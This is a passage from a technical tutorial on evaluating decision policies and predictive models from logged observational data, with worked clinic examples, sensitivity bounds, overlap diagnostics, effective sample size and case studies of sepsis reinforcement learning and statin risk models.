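
For a target policy that always takes the action, the correct weight for a case then lies between 1 + (1/p̂ − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p̂ − 1). Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with identical records. The doctors left 50 untreated, and 40 of those recovered. The estimated propensity of no treatment is 5%, so each untreated patient represents 20 people, and the estimated recovery rate without treatment is 80%. The table shows how the range of possible estimates widens as Γ grows, ignoring random error.

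| Γ | True propensity of no treatment | Weight of an untreated patient | Recovery rate without treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.6% to 9.5% | 10.5 to 39 | 61% to 90% |
| 3 | 1.7% to 13.6% | 7.3 to 58 | 42% to 93% |
| 5 | 1.0% to 20.8% | 4.8 to 96 | 19% to 95% |

The lowest figure for Γ = 2 comes from giving the ten patients who didn't recover the largest possible weight, 39. They then represent 390 of the 1,000 patients, and those who recovered represent the other 610. The range is wide because the action is rare. If the doctors had left half the patients untreated, with the same 80% recovery rate, the range for Γ = 2 would be 70% to 85%. More patients with the same kind of record would not narrow the range.

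Suppose also that 70% of the treated patients recovered. In the log, patients then appear to do better without treatment, by 80% to 70%. A Γ of about 1.5 is enough to remove that advantage, so a modest hidden influence could explain it.

Analysts can't determine the true Γ from the log. They can ask experts to estimate it, or remove a recorded variable such as blood pressure from the propensity model and see how much the odds change. If removing the most important recorded variable changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, a Γ of 5 would require a hidden influence much stronger than any recorded variable. Ek and colleagues recommend trying several values, until the result is no longer informative.

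Edmonds and colleagues use Γ to train a model rather than to evaluate a policy. They look for the risk score that performs best under the least favourable weights Γ allows. They exclude weights that would distort the distribution of recorded states, and they can also assume that caseworkers' extra information improved their decisions on average. They tested the method on 15 public datasets with known outcomes by simulating decision-makers who partly knew each person's outcome in advance, then hiding the outcomes of everyone the simulated decision-makers treated.

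When hidden influence was fairly strong, ordinary propensity weighting had a calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual risk) of 0.201. The new method reduced this to 0.145 at its best settings, still well above the 0.050 achieved by a model trained on all the outcomes. When there was no hidden influence, the new method did worse than ordinary weighting, with errors of 0.074 to 0.117 compared with 0.061.

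### When a model treats its own action as evidence

Hidden influences cause another problem when a model both predicts and acts. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict each item in a record from the items before it. If it is trained on doctors' records, it learns that the doctors' actions carry information about the patient, but the actions it chooses itself don't carry that information.

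Suppose half of patients are robust and half are frail, and doctors can see which but don't record it. They treat 90% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones. Robust patients recover 90% of the time with or without treatment. Frail patients recover 60% of the time with treatment and 30% without.

In the log, 90% of untreated patients are robust, so their recovery rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. If the model withholds treatment from a new patient, that patient still has a 50% chance of being robust, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

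| Action | Recovery rate in the log | Recovery rate if the model chooses the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 84% | 60% |
| Treatment | 63% | 75% |

A model that relied on the log would withhold treatment, which is the worse choice. In causal inference, the first column comes from conditioning on the action and the second from intervening. With h for the hidden condition of the patient, the two calculations are

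conditioning: P(y | a) = Σh P(h | a) P(y | h, a)

intervening: P(y | do(a)) = Σh P(h) P(y | h, a)

The two calculations differ only in whether the action changes the estimate of h. If the doctors had tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, P(h | a) would equal P(h), and both calculations would give the same answer.

In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues analysed this error in models that save computation by predicting only part of what an agent will observe. If the agent's past actions depended on the part left out, the model can make wrong predictions about new actions. They proposed giving the model enough information about how the agent chose, such as the action it intended before random exploration changed it.

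In *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues examined large sequence models and called the resulting errors "auto-suggestive delusions". The errors can build up over a series of decisions. In the example above, a model that withholds treatment would infer that the patient is probably robust, and might skip the next check-up too. Ortega and colleagues show that the model should update its beliefs after observations but not after its own actions. Training on fixed records doesn't teach this distinction when the demonstrator knew something the model can't see.

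### How far observational estimates have missed

Researchers can measure these biases directly where a randomised trial exists. They estimate the effect using observational data in place of the trial's control group, then compare the result with the trial's. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a job-training programme for Americans who had great difficulty finding work. Imbens and Xu report that, in the trial, the programme raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

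The survey groups were very different from the trainees. Male trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the programme, while men in the two surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000 on average. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reported much better results using propensity scores on a subset of the men, for whom the trial showed a gain of $1,794. Imbens and Xu later applied about ten methods, including recent machine-learning ones, to that subset. Several of their estimates were close to $1,794 with one survey, but the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 with the other.

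The close matches may have been partly luck. Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, in which they estimated the programme's effect on earnings in 1975. That effect must be zero because the training came later. With the survey data, every method produced a large negative effect, even after they removed people who had no counterpart in the other group. When they repeated the main analysis on LaLonde's original sample of men, modern methods did not recover the trial's result. A study of lottery winners did pass a placebo test convincingly, helped by records of six years of earnings before each win.

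In the same reanalysis, the survey that gave an accurate average effect gave much less accurate estimates for particular kinds of trainee. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect for each trainee's combination of characteristics. The estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the survey data.

Advertising provides far larger tests. An earlier study by Gordon and other colleagues used 15 randomised trials at Facebook. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and colleagues used 663, with about 7.9 billion records and more than 5,000 features. They ignored each trial's control group and compared users who saw an ad with users who were eligible but did not see it. They used two methods. Propensity score matching compared users with similar estimated probabilities of seeing the ad, and double machine learning combined a model of who sees the ad with a model of who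 responds. The table gives the median lift, the percentage increase in responses caused by an ad.

| Response | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually did better than a raw comparison but still overestimated the effect several times over. Errors tended to be larger in campaigns where most eligible users saw the ad, which left few unexposed users to compare them with. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook chooses ads through rapid auctions, using information that changes from one auction to the next, and advertising platforms typically don't keep that information. To reconstruct the propensities,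 a platform would have to log what determined whether each ad entered an auction, won it and appeared on the screen.

These failures don't show that observational estimates are always this poor. LaLonde's comparison groups came from a different population, and Facebook's system selects people it predicts will respond. But many analysts would consider the data good in both cases, and the main analysis could not have revealed the size of the error in either case without a trial.

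*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) makes a comparison in a smaller, more controlled setting. It reanalyses a randomised study from which other researchers had removed every participant whose assigned treatment differed from the one they preferred, so the remaining data resemble a study in which people chose their own treatment. The full trial gave an effect of 0.76. Propensity-weighted estimates were far from this figure, and their 95% intervals included it only because they were so wide. A Bayesian method that estimated all parts of the model together recovered the trial's result.

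Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, stopped trying to reconstruct Facebook's choices. They treated each of 2,226 trials as one training example and learned to predict a campaign's effect from its overall features, including how many people clicked and then bought something. Such features would bias an ordinary causal analysis, but they are usable here because the trials measure the effects and the features are only used to predict them. In the latest version of the paper (April 2026), the predictions explained 88% of the variation in effect per dollar across held-out trials, compared with 19% for the industry's usual method of crediting the last ad clicked. The predictions explained 37% with only 50 training trials, and 72% for advertisers with no trials in the training data.

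## Measuring which states and actions the data cover

An analyst who knows or has estimated the propensities can check how much of a log is relevant to a target policy. The checks below don't use the outcomes, so they can be run before the analyst learns whether the new policy looks good. The example is again the invented clinic, with 10,000 records and a proposal to treat nobody.

### From counts to effective sample size

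Counting records by group and action comes first because it needs no model.

| Patients | Logged action | Records | Propensity | Weight under "treat nobody" | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | treated | 400 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | untreated | 7,600 | 95% | 1.05 | 8,000 |
| Severe | treated | 1,900 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | untreated | 100 | 5% | 20 | 2,000 |

The policy matches what the doctors did in 7,700 rows, and only 100 of those rows concern severe patients. A count like this works if the analyst has already identified the right groups. With dozens of state variables, most cells of the table would be empty, so the analyst would have to rely on propensities instead.

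The next check is the distribution of those propensities. The analyst should calculate the propensity of the target policy's action for every patient, including those who received a different action. Looking only at patients whose action matched the policy would hide the clinic's problem, because severe patients have a 5% chance of going untreated and so rarely appear in that group.

The analyst should next check that the importance weights average close to 1 over the whole log, then look at the largest weights and their share of the total. In the clinic, the 100 severe patients are 1.3% of the usable rows but account for 20% of the total weight.

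Effective sample size condenses the weights into one number. If outcomes vary equally in every group, with variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of n records has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the clinic, this is 10,000² / (7,600 × 1.053² + 100 × 20²), or about 2,065. The 7,700 usable rows estimate the policy's value about as precisely as 2,065 equally weighted rows would, but all the information about severe patients comes from 100 people.

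The same log gives very different figures for other policies:

| Target policy | Rows with non-zero weight | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat nobody | 7,700 | 20 | 2,065 |
| Treat everyone | 2,300 | 20 | 617 |
| Treat all severe patients and no mild ones | 9,500 | 1.05 | 9,500 |
| Current practice, but leave 10% of severe patients untreated | 10,000 | 2 | 9,896 |

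The last row looks almost perfect, and the estimate of that policy's overall value would be precise. But the clinic would want to know how the change affects the additional patients left untreated, and the evidence on that still comes from the same 100 records.

Effective sample size can rise when coverage gets worse. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the log would contain 7,600 untreated patients, all mild and all with the same weight. The effective sample size for treating nobody would then be 7,600, more than three times the earlier figure, although the log would have no information about how severe patients, a fifth of the total, fare without treatment. The average weight would reveal this gap, because it would be 0.8 instead of 1.

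### Describing the covered region in readable rules

*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) introduces OverRule, a method that describes the covered region in short rules, such as "under 30 and female, or married". A doctor can use these rules to see which patients an estimate applies to, which isn't possible with a single number.

OverRule counts a state as covered if it lies in a region of the state space where the data contain records and every action under comparison has a propensity above a threshold ε. The first condition matters because a propensity model will return a moderate value even for a kind of patient absent from its training data.

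The method has three steps:

1. It scatters artificial records evenly over all possible states, then looks for a short rule that includes nearly all the real records and as few artificial ones as possible. This finds the region where data exist.
2. It fits an ordinary propensity model within that region and labels each record according to whether the propensities exceed ε.
3. It looks for a second short rule that reproduces those labels.

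Evaluating a target policy requires the propensity condition to hold only for actions the policy might take. In the clinic, with ε at 10%, no patient is covered for a comparison of treatment with no treatment, because each group had only a 5% chance of one of the two options. For a policy of treating nobody, the rule for who is covered would be "mild illness". With ε at 1%, the rule would include everyone, so the threshold needs to be reported with the rule.

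Oberst and colleagues tested OverRule on LaLonde's job-training data, combined with a comparison group from outside the trial. They treated the trial's participants as the true covered group, although a few of the outsiders may also have been comparable. The rules had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies inside and outside the covered group) of 88%, compared with 96% for the logistic regression they summarised. An older method, which Fogarty and colleagues (2014) developed for a study of severe sepsis in *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference*, reached 80% using the same regression. This method describes the covered group as a single box, with one range for each variable.

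In another test, on opioid prescriptions after surgery, the rules identified 27% of patients as plausible candidates for both high and low doses. Two surgeons and a medical student found most of the rules consistent with what they expected. They were surprised that one rule divided heart-surgery patients by whether they had also had a urinary procedure. Part of the reason for the division was that hospitals billed catheters as urinary procedures, so the variable may have indicated a more serious heart operation. Reviewers would probably not have noticed this in a table of propensities. However, errors in the propensity model carry over to the rules.

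### More variables, less coverage

Analysts usually guard against unrecorded confounders by recording more variables about each case. But the extra variables also make the logged action easier to predict, which moves the propensities closer to 0 and 1.

Suppose doctors treat half their patients. Several findings each occur in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, independently within each group. The table shows what happens to a patient who has every finding the analyst includes.

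| Findings included | Propensity of no treatment | Weight if untreated, under "treat nobody" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 82 |
| 6 | 0.14% | 730 |

The doctors behave identically in every row. Only the analyst's description of the patients changes.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how demanding the stricter version of coverage becomes. If every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, no model can predict the action with an accuracy above 1 − η. It follows that

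share of cases with propensities between η and 1 − η ≤ (1 − accuracy) / η

If a model predicts doctors' choices with 96% accuracy, at most 40% of patients can have propensities between 10% and 90%. At 99% accuracy, at most 10% can. Analysts often trim the data by dropping patients outside such a range. With many variables, trimming may discard most of the data, and the estimate then applies only to the patients who remain.

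D'Amour and colleagues also derived a limit on how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. For independent variables, equal-sized groups and η = 0.1, the average difference between the groups' means can be at most about 2.7/√p standard deviations, where p is the number of variables. The limit is 0.84 standard deviations with 10 variables and 0.27 with 100. So an analyst who assumes strict coverage with 100 independent variables is also assuming that the treated and untreated patients were nearly alike on most measures. The limit is looser when the variables are strongly correlated, because each additional variable then adds little new information.

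Two of the conditions for learning from a log therefore conflict directly. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) notes that additional variables usually make it more plausible that every confounder is recorded, but less plausible that the data have coverage. Intensive care has both problems. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) observes that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that are incompletely recorded. Adding those reasons to the state would show that many of these patients had almost no chance of receiving any other treatment.

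An analyst can sometimes avoid this conflict. If a program drew the actions at random with known probabilities, extra variables don't change the propensities. It is also better to leave out variables that predict the action but affect the outcome only through it. For example, which doctor was on duty may predict the treatment well but have no other effect on the outcome, so including it would weaken coverage without removing any confounding. But an analyst needs outside knowledge to identify such variables. If a variable affects the outcome in some other way, dropping it makes coverage look better without improving it.

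### The 2018 sepsis study

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but there is little consensus on the right doses. In the late 2010s, several groups used reinforcement learning to look for better doses in hospital records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked whether anyone could tell from the same records if the resulting policies were better.

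They used 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 47 measurements summarised every four hours. They divided the doses of each of two drugs into five levels, which gave 25 actions, and grouped the measurements into 750 clusters that served as states. They learned a policy from 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 3,855, repeating this for 50 random splits.

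The learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. Because the data included no very sick patients who went untreated, the algorithm estimated that something doctors rarely or never tried might be better than treatments with known bad results.

The policy named one action for each state, so a patient had a non-zero weight only if the doctors had chosen that action in every interval of the stay. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients met this condition. Gottesman and colleagues then tried the policy closest to the doctors' own, which always took the doctors' most common action in each state, and it matched 167 patients, or 4%. They called these counts effective sample sizes. The value from the formula above can't exceed the count and is usually lower.

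The matching patients also had shorter stays. Those whose treatment matched the learned policy stayed for an average of 3.7 intervals, and those whose treatment matched the most-common-action policy stayed for 6, compared with 13 for patients in general. In a longer stay, doctors have more chances to depart from the policy. If they agreed with it 80% of the time, independently in each interval, they would match it throughout 41% of four-interval stays but only 5.5% of thirteen-interval ones.

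These gaps distorted the value estimates. One estimator, which reweighted the outcomes without a predictive model, ranked a policy of never treating anyone above the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients it could use for that policy were those who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. Another estimator, which added a model of outcomes, favoured the learned policy, but the model greatly overestimated that policy's value. Its own estimate was 70, while the doctors scored about 30 and a policy with no deaths would have scored about 50 unless it also shortened stays.

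Instead of using such estimators, some researchers had plotted death rates against the difference between the dose the learned policy recommended and the dose each patient received. In the 2018 data, patients whose doctors had given close to the recommended dose died least often, which seemed to support the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment, and got similar U-shaped curves, with all three indistinguishable for vasopressors.

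The no-treatment curve explains why. If the recommended dose is always zero, the difference equals the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. The other policies produced nearly the same curve because most of the dose levels they could recommend were tiny compared with the largest doses in the data.

The definition of a state mattered too. In a simpler version with 100 clusters, rerunning the clustering from different random starting points produced policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to always inspect the weights, to consider only actions that doctors had taken often enough to evaluate, and to prefer policies that resemble current practice or allow several actions in each state.

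### Sepsis and intensive-care research since then

Some recent studies consider coverage when choosing a policy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III and rejected candidate policies whose effective sample size fell below a cut-off. To avoid zero weights, they evaluated policies that followed the doctors' estimated choices 10% of the time.

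Sun and Tang's results show why a cut-off for effective sample size is needed. Across candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small, and declined as it grew. One policy had an estimated survival of 96.9%, compared with the doctors' 94.1%, but its effective sample was only about two patients. Another, with an effective sample of 162, had an estimate of 94.9% and an interval that included the doctors' figure. Sun and Tang set the cut-offs by hand and acknowledge that no standard exists.

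Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, proposes that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the test data. Rhee studied drug choices for 44,894 Korean stroke patients and found an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.21%. Each patient had only two decisions, so long sequences can't explain the low figure. Rhee attributes it to imbalance between the treatments, since the most common was given 35 times as often as the rarest. None of the three widely cited clinical papers that Rhee reviewed had reported an effective sample size. The 10% threshold comes from experience with one registry, and a percentage is an odd standard for precision, because precision depends on the absolute effective sample size. Ten per cent would be 50 patients in a test set of 500 and almost 4,500 in Rhee's.

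The diagnostics can still be poor in studies that report them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes doses and a second model chooses among them. On 500 test patients, the system's estimated value exceeded the doctors' by 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even after the researchers capped the weight ratio for each decision at 20, which affected 47% of the ratios.

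Pei and colleagues report that, with so little effective data, the estimate depends mostly on a model of outcomes, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting that model. They also found an effective sample size of 2.46 for a simple model trained to imitate the doctors. Small differences between that model's action probabilities and the estimated propensities had multiplied over each patient's stay, so even a policy that resembles current practice can be hard to evaluate.

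Other checks are no more reassuring. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, tested whether weighting made patients with different treatment histories comparable in the standard sepsis set-up. They concluded that either existing studies have a high risk of bias or the available balance checks are too noisy for such long sequences. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how severe each patient's illness would become. Adding the doses that doctors went on to give as an input barely improved the predictions. The doses varied, but perhaps not in ways that made a measurable difference. If so, good propensities alone would not make the log informative about treatment.

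Some recent papers also continue older practices. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) relates outcomes to the distance between recommended and actual doses, though it describes the analysis as observational rather than causal. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with doctors and how far its choices differ from theirs. Those figures describe single decisions, and the imitation policy's result shows that they may imply little about a whole stay.

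A more promising change is to design the policy to stay close to decisions the data cover. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) prevented their algorithm from choosing actions that doctors were unlikely to take. Pei and colleagues went further at a second hospital, in Beijing, with 571 patients. They blended each proposed policy with the doctors' estimated policy, using validation patients to set the strength of the blend. At every time step, the effective sample size had to be at least 10 patients or 10% of the validation group, whichever was larger, and no patient could normally carry more than a tenth of the weight. Under these limits, the estimated advantage over the doctors was smaller, and its interval included zero.

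## Scoring a predictive model on actions the logger seldom took

If a log covers an action, even thinly, an analyst can estimate how accurate a model would be if everyone received that action. In the notation used earlier, the quantity to estimate is

counterfactual error = Σx p(x) e(x,a)

For the clinic's model and a policy of treating nobody, the right figure is 0.058. The ordinary test set gave 0.0124, and the untreated rows alone gave 0.0131. Boyer and colleagues describe three ways to get the right figure from the same test set, all of which require consistency, coverage and no unrecorded confounder.

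### Three estimators of the same error

The first estimator uses only the rows with action a and divides each squared error by the propensity:

weighting = (1/n) Σi [1{ai = a} / π̂0(a|xi)] × (yi − f(xi,a))²

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 test records. The 7,600 mild untreated patients have a weight of 1.053 and an average squared error of 0.01, so they contribute 80 to the weighted sum. The 100 severe untreated patients have a weight of 20 and an average squared error of 0.25, so they contribute 500. Dividing the total of 580 by 10,000 gives an estimated mean squared error of 0.058. The 100 severe patients account for 86% of that estimate, so its precision depends mainly on their data.

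The second estimator uses another model, ê(x,a), which predicts the size of the first model's squared error from the state. The analyst fits it to the test rows with action a, then averages its predictions over all the test rows, including those with other actions:

loss model = (1/n) Σi ê(xi,a)

In the clinic this is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25, again 0.058. If the outcome is yes or no, modeling its probability is enough, because the expected squared error can be calculated from that probability.

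The doubly robust estimator starts from the loss model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

doubly robust = (1/n) Σi { ê(xi,a) + [1{ai = a} / π̂0(a|xi)] × [(yi − f(xi,a))² − ê(xi,a)] }

The table shows what each estimator would give on average if the clinic's analyst made a serious mistake. The wrong propensity model gives every patient a 77% chance of going untreated, which is correct overall but not within either group. The wrong loss model predicts a squared error of 0.01 for everyone.

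| Analyst's mistake | Weighting | Loss model | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Wrong propensities | 0.013 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Wrong loss model | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Both | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The doubly robust estimator's bias is a product of the two mistakes:

bias = Σx p(x) × [e(x,a) − ê(x,a)] × [π0(a|x)/π̂0(a|x) − 1]

It is zero if either bracket is zero in every state, and small if both are small. Suppose the analyst estimates the propensity for severe patients as 6% instead of 5%, and the model's squared error for them as 0.20 instead of 0.25. The estimate from weighting alone is then too low by 0.008 and the estimate from the loss model alone by 0.010, but the doubly robust estimate is too low by less than 0.002. Because the two errors are multiplied together, flexible machine-learning methods are practical for fitting both parts,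 even though they tend to converge slowly.

None of this requires f, the model under test, to be correct. Once f is fixed, its squared error on a patient is a number that depends on the patient's outcome, so an analyst can estimate its average under action a the same way they would for any other outcome. The model can also use fewer variables than the analyst. A risk calculator might use only age and blood pressure, but the test data must also include whatever else influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

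Boyer and colleagues suggest that weighting may be better when the analyst knows a lot about how the logger chose actions, or when the outcome is very rare. The loss model may be better when the analyst understands the process behind the outcomes well. The analyst can score a model under a policy that mixes actions, such as treating 20% of patients, by replacing the inverse propensity with the importance weight.

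### Tests on simulated patients

In Boyer and colleagues' first simulation, described earlier, ordinary test error was lower for the worse model, but weighting recovered the true errors of 3.6 and 1.0. They then repeated the comparison with two models of the wrong form, both fitting a straight line to a curved relation. The model with the lower ordinary test error (16.8 against 19.5) again had the higher true error (17.5 against 15.0). Weighting recovered both true errors.

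The second simulation examined mistakes in the propensities and the loss model. About 55% of the simulated patients received treatment, and the tested model again had the wrong form. Its true squared error without treatment was 0.211, and its ordinary test error averaged 0.207.

| Analyst's models | Weighting | Loss model | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
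| Wrong propensities | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Wrong loss model | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.211 |
| Flexible models for both | 0.214 | 0.213 | 0.211 |

With the wrong propensities, weighting was further from the truth than the ordinary, uncorrected test error. When both of the analyst's models were wrong, all three estimators were biased, but even the largest bias in the table was smaller than the typical random error in a single run. When both models were right, weighting varied about 55% more from run to run than the loss model did, and the doubly robust estimator fell between them.

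### Predicting heart disease without statins

American guidelines recommend statins for certain adults whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%. The relevant risk is a person's risk without statins, but many people in any long study start taking them. Boyer and colleagues selected 4,149 participants with no history of heart disease or statin use from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, which recruited adults in six American communities from 2000 to 2002. Of these participants, 288 later had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event. The researchers used half of the data for training and half for testing.

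The two models used the same predictors. The standard model ignored statin use. The tailored model left out each person's follow-up after they started statins and gave more weight to similar people who had not started. The table shows the squared error of each model, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method of scoring | Standard model | Tailored model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test error | 0.069 (0.003) | 0.072 (0.003) |
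| Loss model | 0.086 (0.005) | 0.085 (0.004) |
| Weighting | 0.109 (0.013) | 0.099 (0.009) |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 (0.006) | 0.087 (0.005) |

The doubly robust estimate of the standard model's error without statins is 30% higher than its ordinary test error. All three corrected estimates also reverse the ordinary ranking, giving the tailored model the lower error. That reversal is weaker evidence, because the two models' doubly robust estimates differ by only 0.003. In a separate calibration check, the standard model generally underestimated the risk without statins, as expected if statins had prevented some events among the patients in its training data.

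The three corrected estimates for the standard model range from 0.086 to 0.109. If the propensity model and the loss model were both right, the estimates would differ only by chance. Chance may account for part of the gap, since the weighting estimate has a standard error of 0.013, but Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two models may be wrong. The doubly robust estimate could also be wrong, because it is reliable only if at least one of them is right.

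When the estimates disagree in this way, an analyst can test the propensities by checking their calibration within groups, and the loss model by checking its predictions on held-out rows where the logger took action a. If both pass, the problem may be in states where the action is so rare that weighting relies on a few large weights and the loss model extrapolates. Agreement between the three estimates is some evidence that the models are sound, but it does not rule out unrecorded confounders, which would bias all three.

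### Calibration and ranking

Squared error combines several kinds of failure. A doctor who tells a patient that their risk is 20% needs the model to be calibrated, while a clinic with limited places needs it to rank patients correctly. Calibration and ranking accuracy both have counterfactual versions.

A model that correctly predicts patients' risk without treatment can look badly calibrated if doctors treat some of them. Suppose it predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, and doctors give half of them a drug that halves that risk. About 15 patients will have the event instead of 20, so the model appears to overestimate risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) describes this as bias caused by treatment rather than true miscalibration.

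To check calibration under action a, an analyst groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with the weighted frequency of the event among its members who received a. Neher and Wolfson replace each patient's recorded outcome with a doubly robust estimate of the outcome without treatment, then search for subgroups in which predictions and estimates diverge. They tested six models that predict death after a heart attack and found that performance varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

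The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who doesn't. The counterfactual version uses pairs of patients who both received action a, with weights wi = 1/π̂0(a|xi):

AUC under a = Σ wi wj 1{f(xi) > f(xj)} / Σ wi wj

Both sums run over pairs in which patient i had the event and patient j did not. Each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights, so thin coverage is a bigger problem here. In the clinic, a pair of severe untreated patients would have a weight of 400, and a pair of mild untreated patients about 1.1.

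In a randomised trial, an analyst could calculate the AUC without intervention from the control group alone, but would lose the data on the treated participants. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes including them, weighted by each person's estimated probability of having the outcome without the intervention. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on how accurate those estimates are.

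### Treatment that continues over time

Patients can start or stop a treatment at any visit, so few may follow one strategy throughout. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted risk under specified treatments, none of which had assessed the accuracy of its predictions. Their own method has two steps. For a strategy such as "never treat", they stop counting a patient's follow-up as soon as the patient starts treatment. Then they weight the patients who remain by

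weight at time t = Πs≤t 1 / P(action the strategy requires at visit s | history so far)

If similar patients have a 90% chance of staying untreated at each visit, a patient who is still untreated after five visits represents 1.7 people, or 32 if the chance is 50%. The analyst should estimate these probabilities from the test data, since the doctors there may have treated patients differently from the doctors in the training data.

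With these weights, Keogh and van Geloven estimate calibration, ranking and squared error under each strategy. In simulations, the estimates matched the true performance of a good model. They also detected one model that had learned from a higher-risk population and another that received a badly measured predictor. When the researchers deliberately violated the method's assumptions, the estimates were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than estimates from only the patients who had followed the strategy.

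They then applied the method to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for liver transplants. The models predicted the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because their health worsened, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

| Measure | No transplant | Transplant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
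| Probability of ranking a pair of patients correctly | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Reduction in squared error compared with giving everyone the average risk | 67% | 12% |

The predictions were about right on average under both strategies. But they were far better at identifying who would do badly without a transplant than who would do badly after one. Their ranking of patients by risk after a transplant was only slightly better than chance. A hospital deciding who should receive an organ would want accurate rankings both with and without a transplant, and a single overall score would have hidden the difference.

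*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) instead estimates how long each patient would have survived under the strategy, then applies the standard measures to those estimates. This is convenient, but any mistake in the model that estimates the survival times carries over into the score.

### Choosing between models of a treatment's effect

An analyst can use the corrected errors in cross-validation to choose between models that predict the outcome of one action. It is harder to choose between models of a treatment's effect, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x], where 1 means treatment and 0 means no treatment. No patient's record contains both outcomes, so the predicted difference can't be compared directly with an observed one.

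Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, point out that a model can also be better at predicting outcomes and worse at predicting effects. Suppose 60% of a group of patients would recover with treatment and 50% without it:

| | With treatment | Without treatment | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model A | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
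| Model B | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

Model A predicts both outcomes much more accurately than Model B, but its errors have opposite signs, so they add up when one outcome is subtracted from the other, while Model B's errors cancel. Weighting wouldn't help, because Model A does predict each outcome better.

One alternative is to fit a new effect model to held-out data and prefer the candidate closest to it. In experiments, Curth and van der Schaar found that this tends to favour candidates built in the same way as the new model. Another is to construct a number for each patient that equals the effect on average. The doubly robust version is

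ỹ = f̂(x,1) − f̂(x,0) + 1{A = 1}(y − f̂(x,1))/π̂0(1|x) − 1{A = 0}(y − f̂(x,0))/π̂0(0|x)

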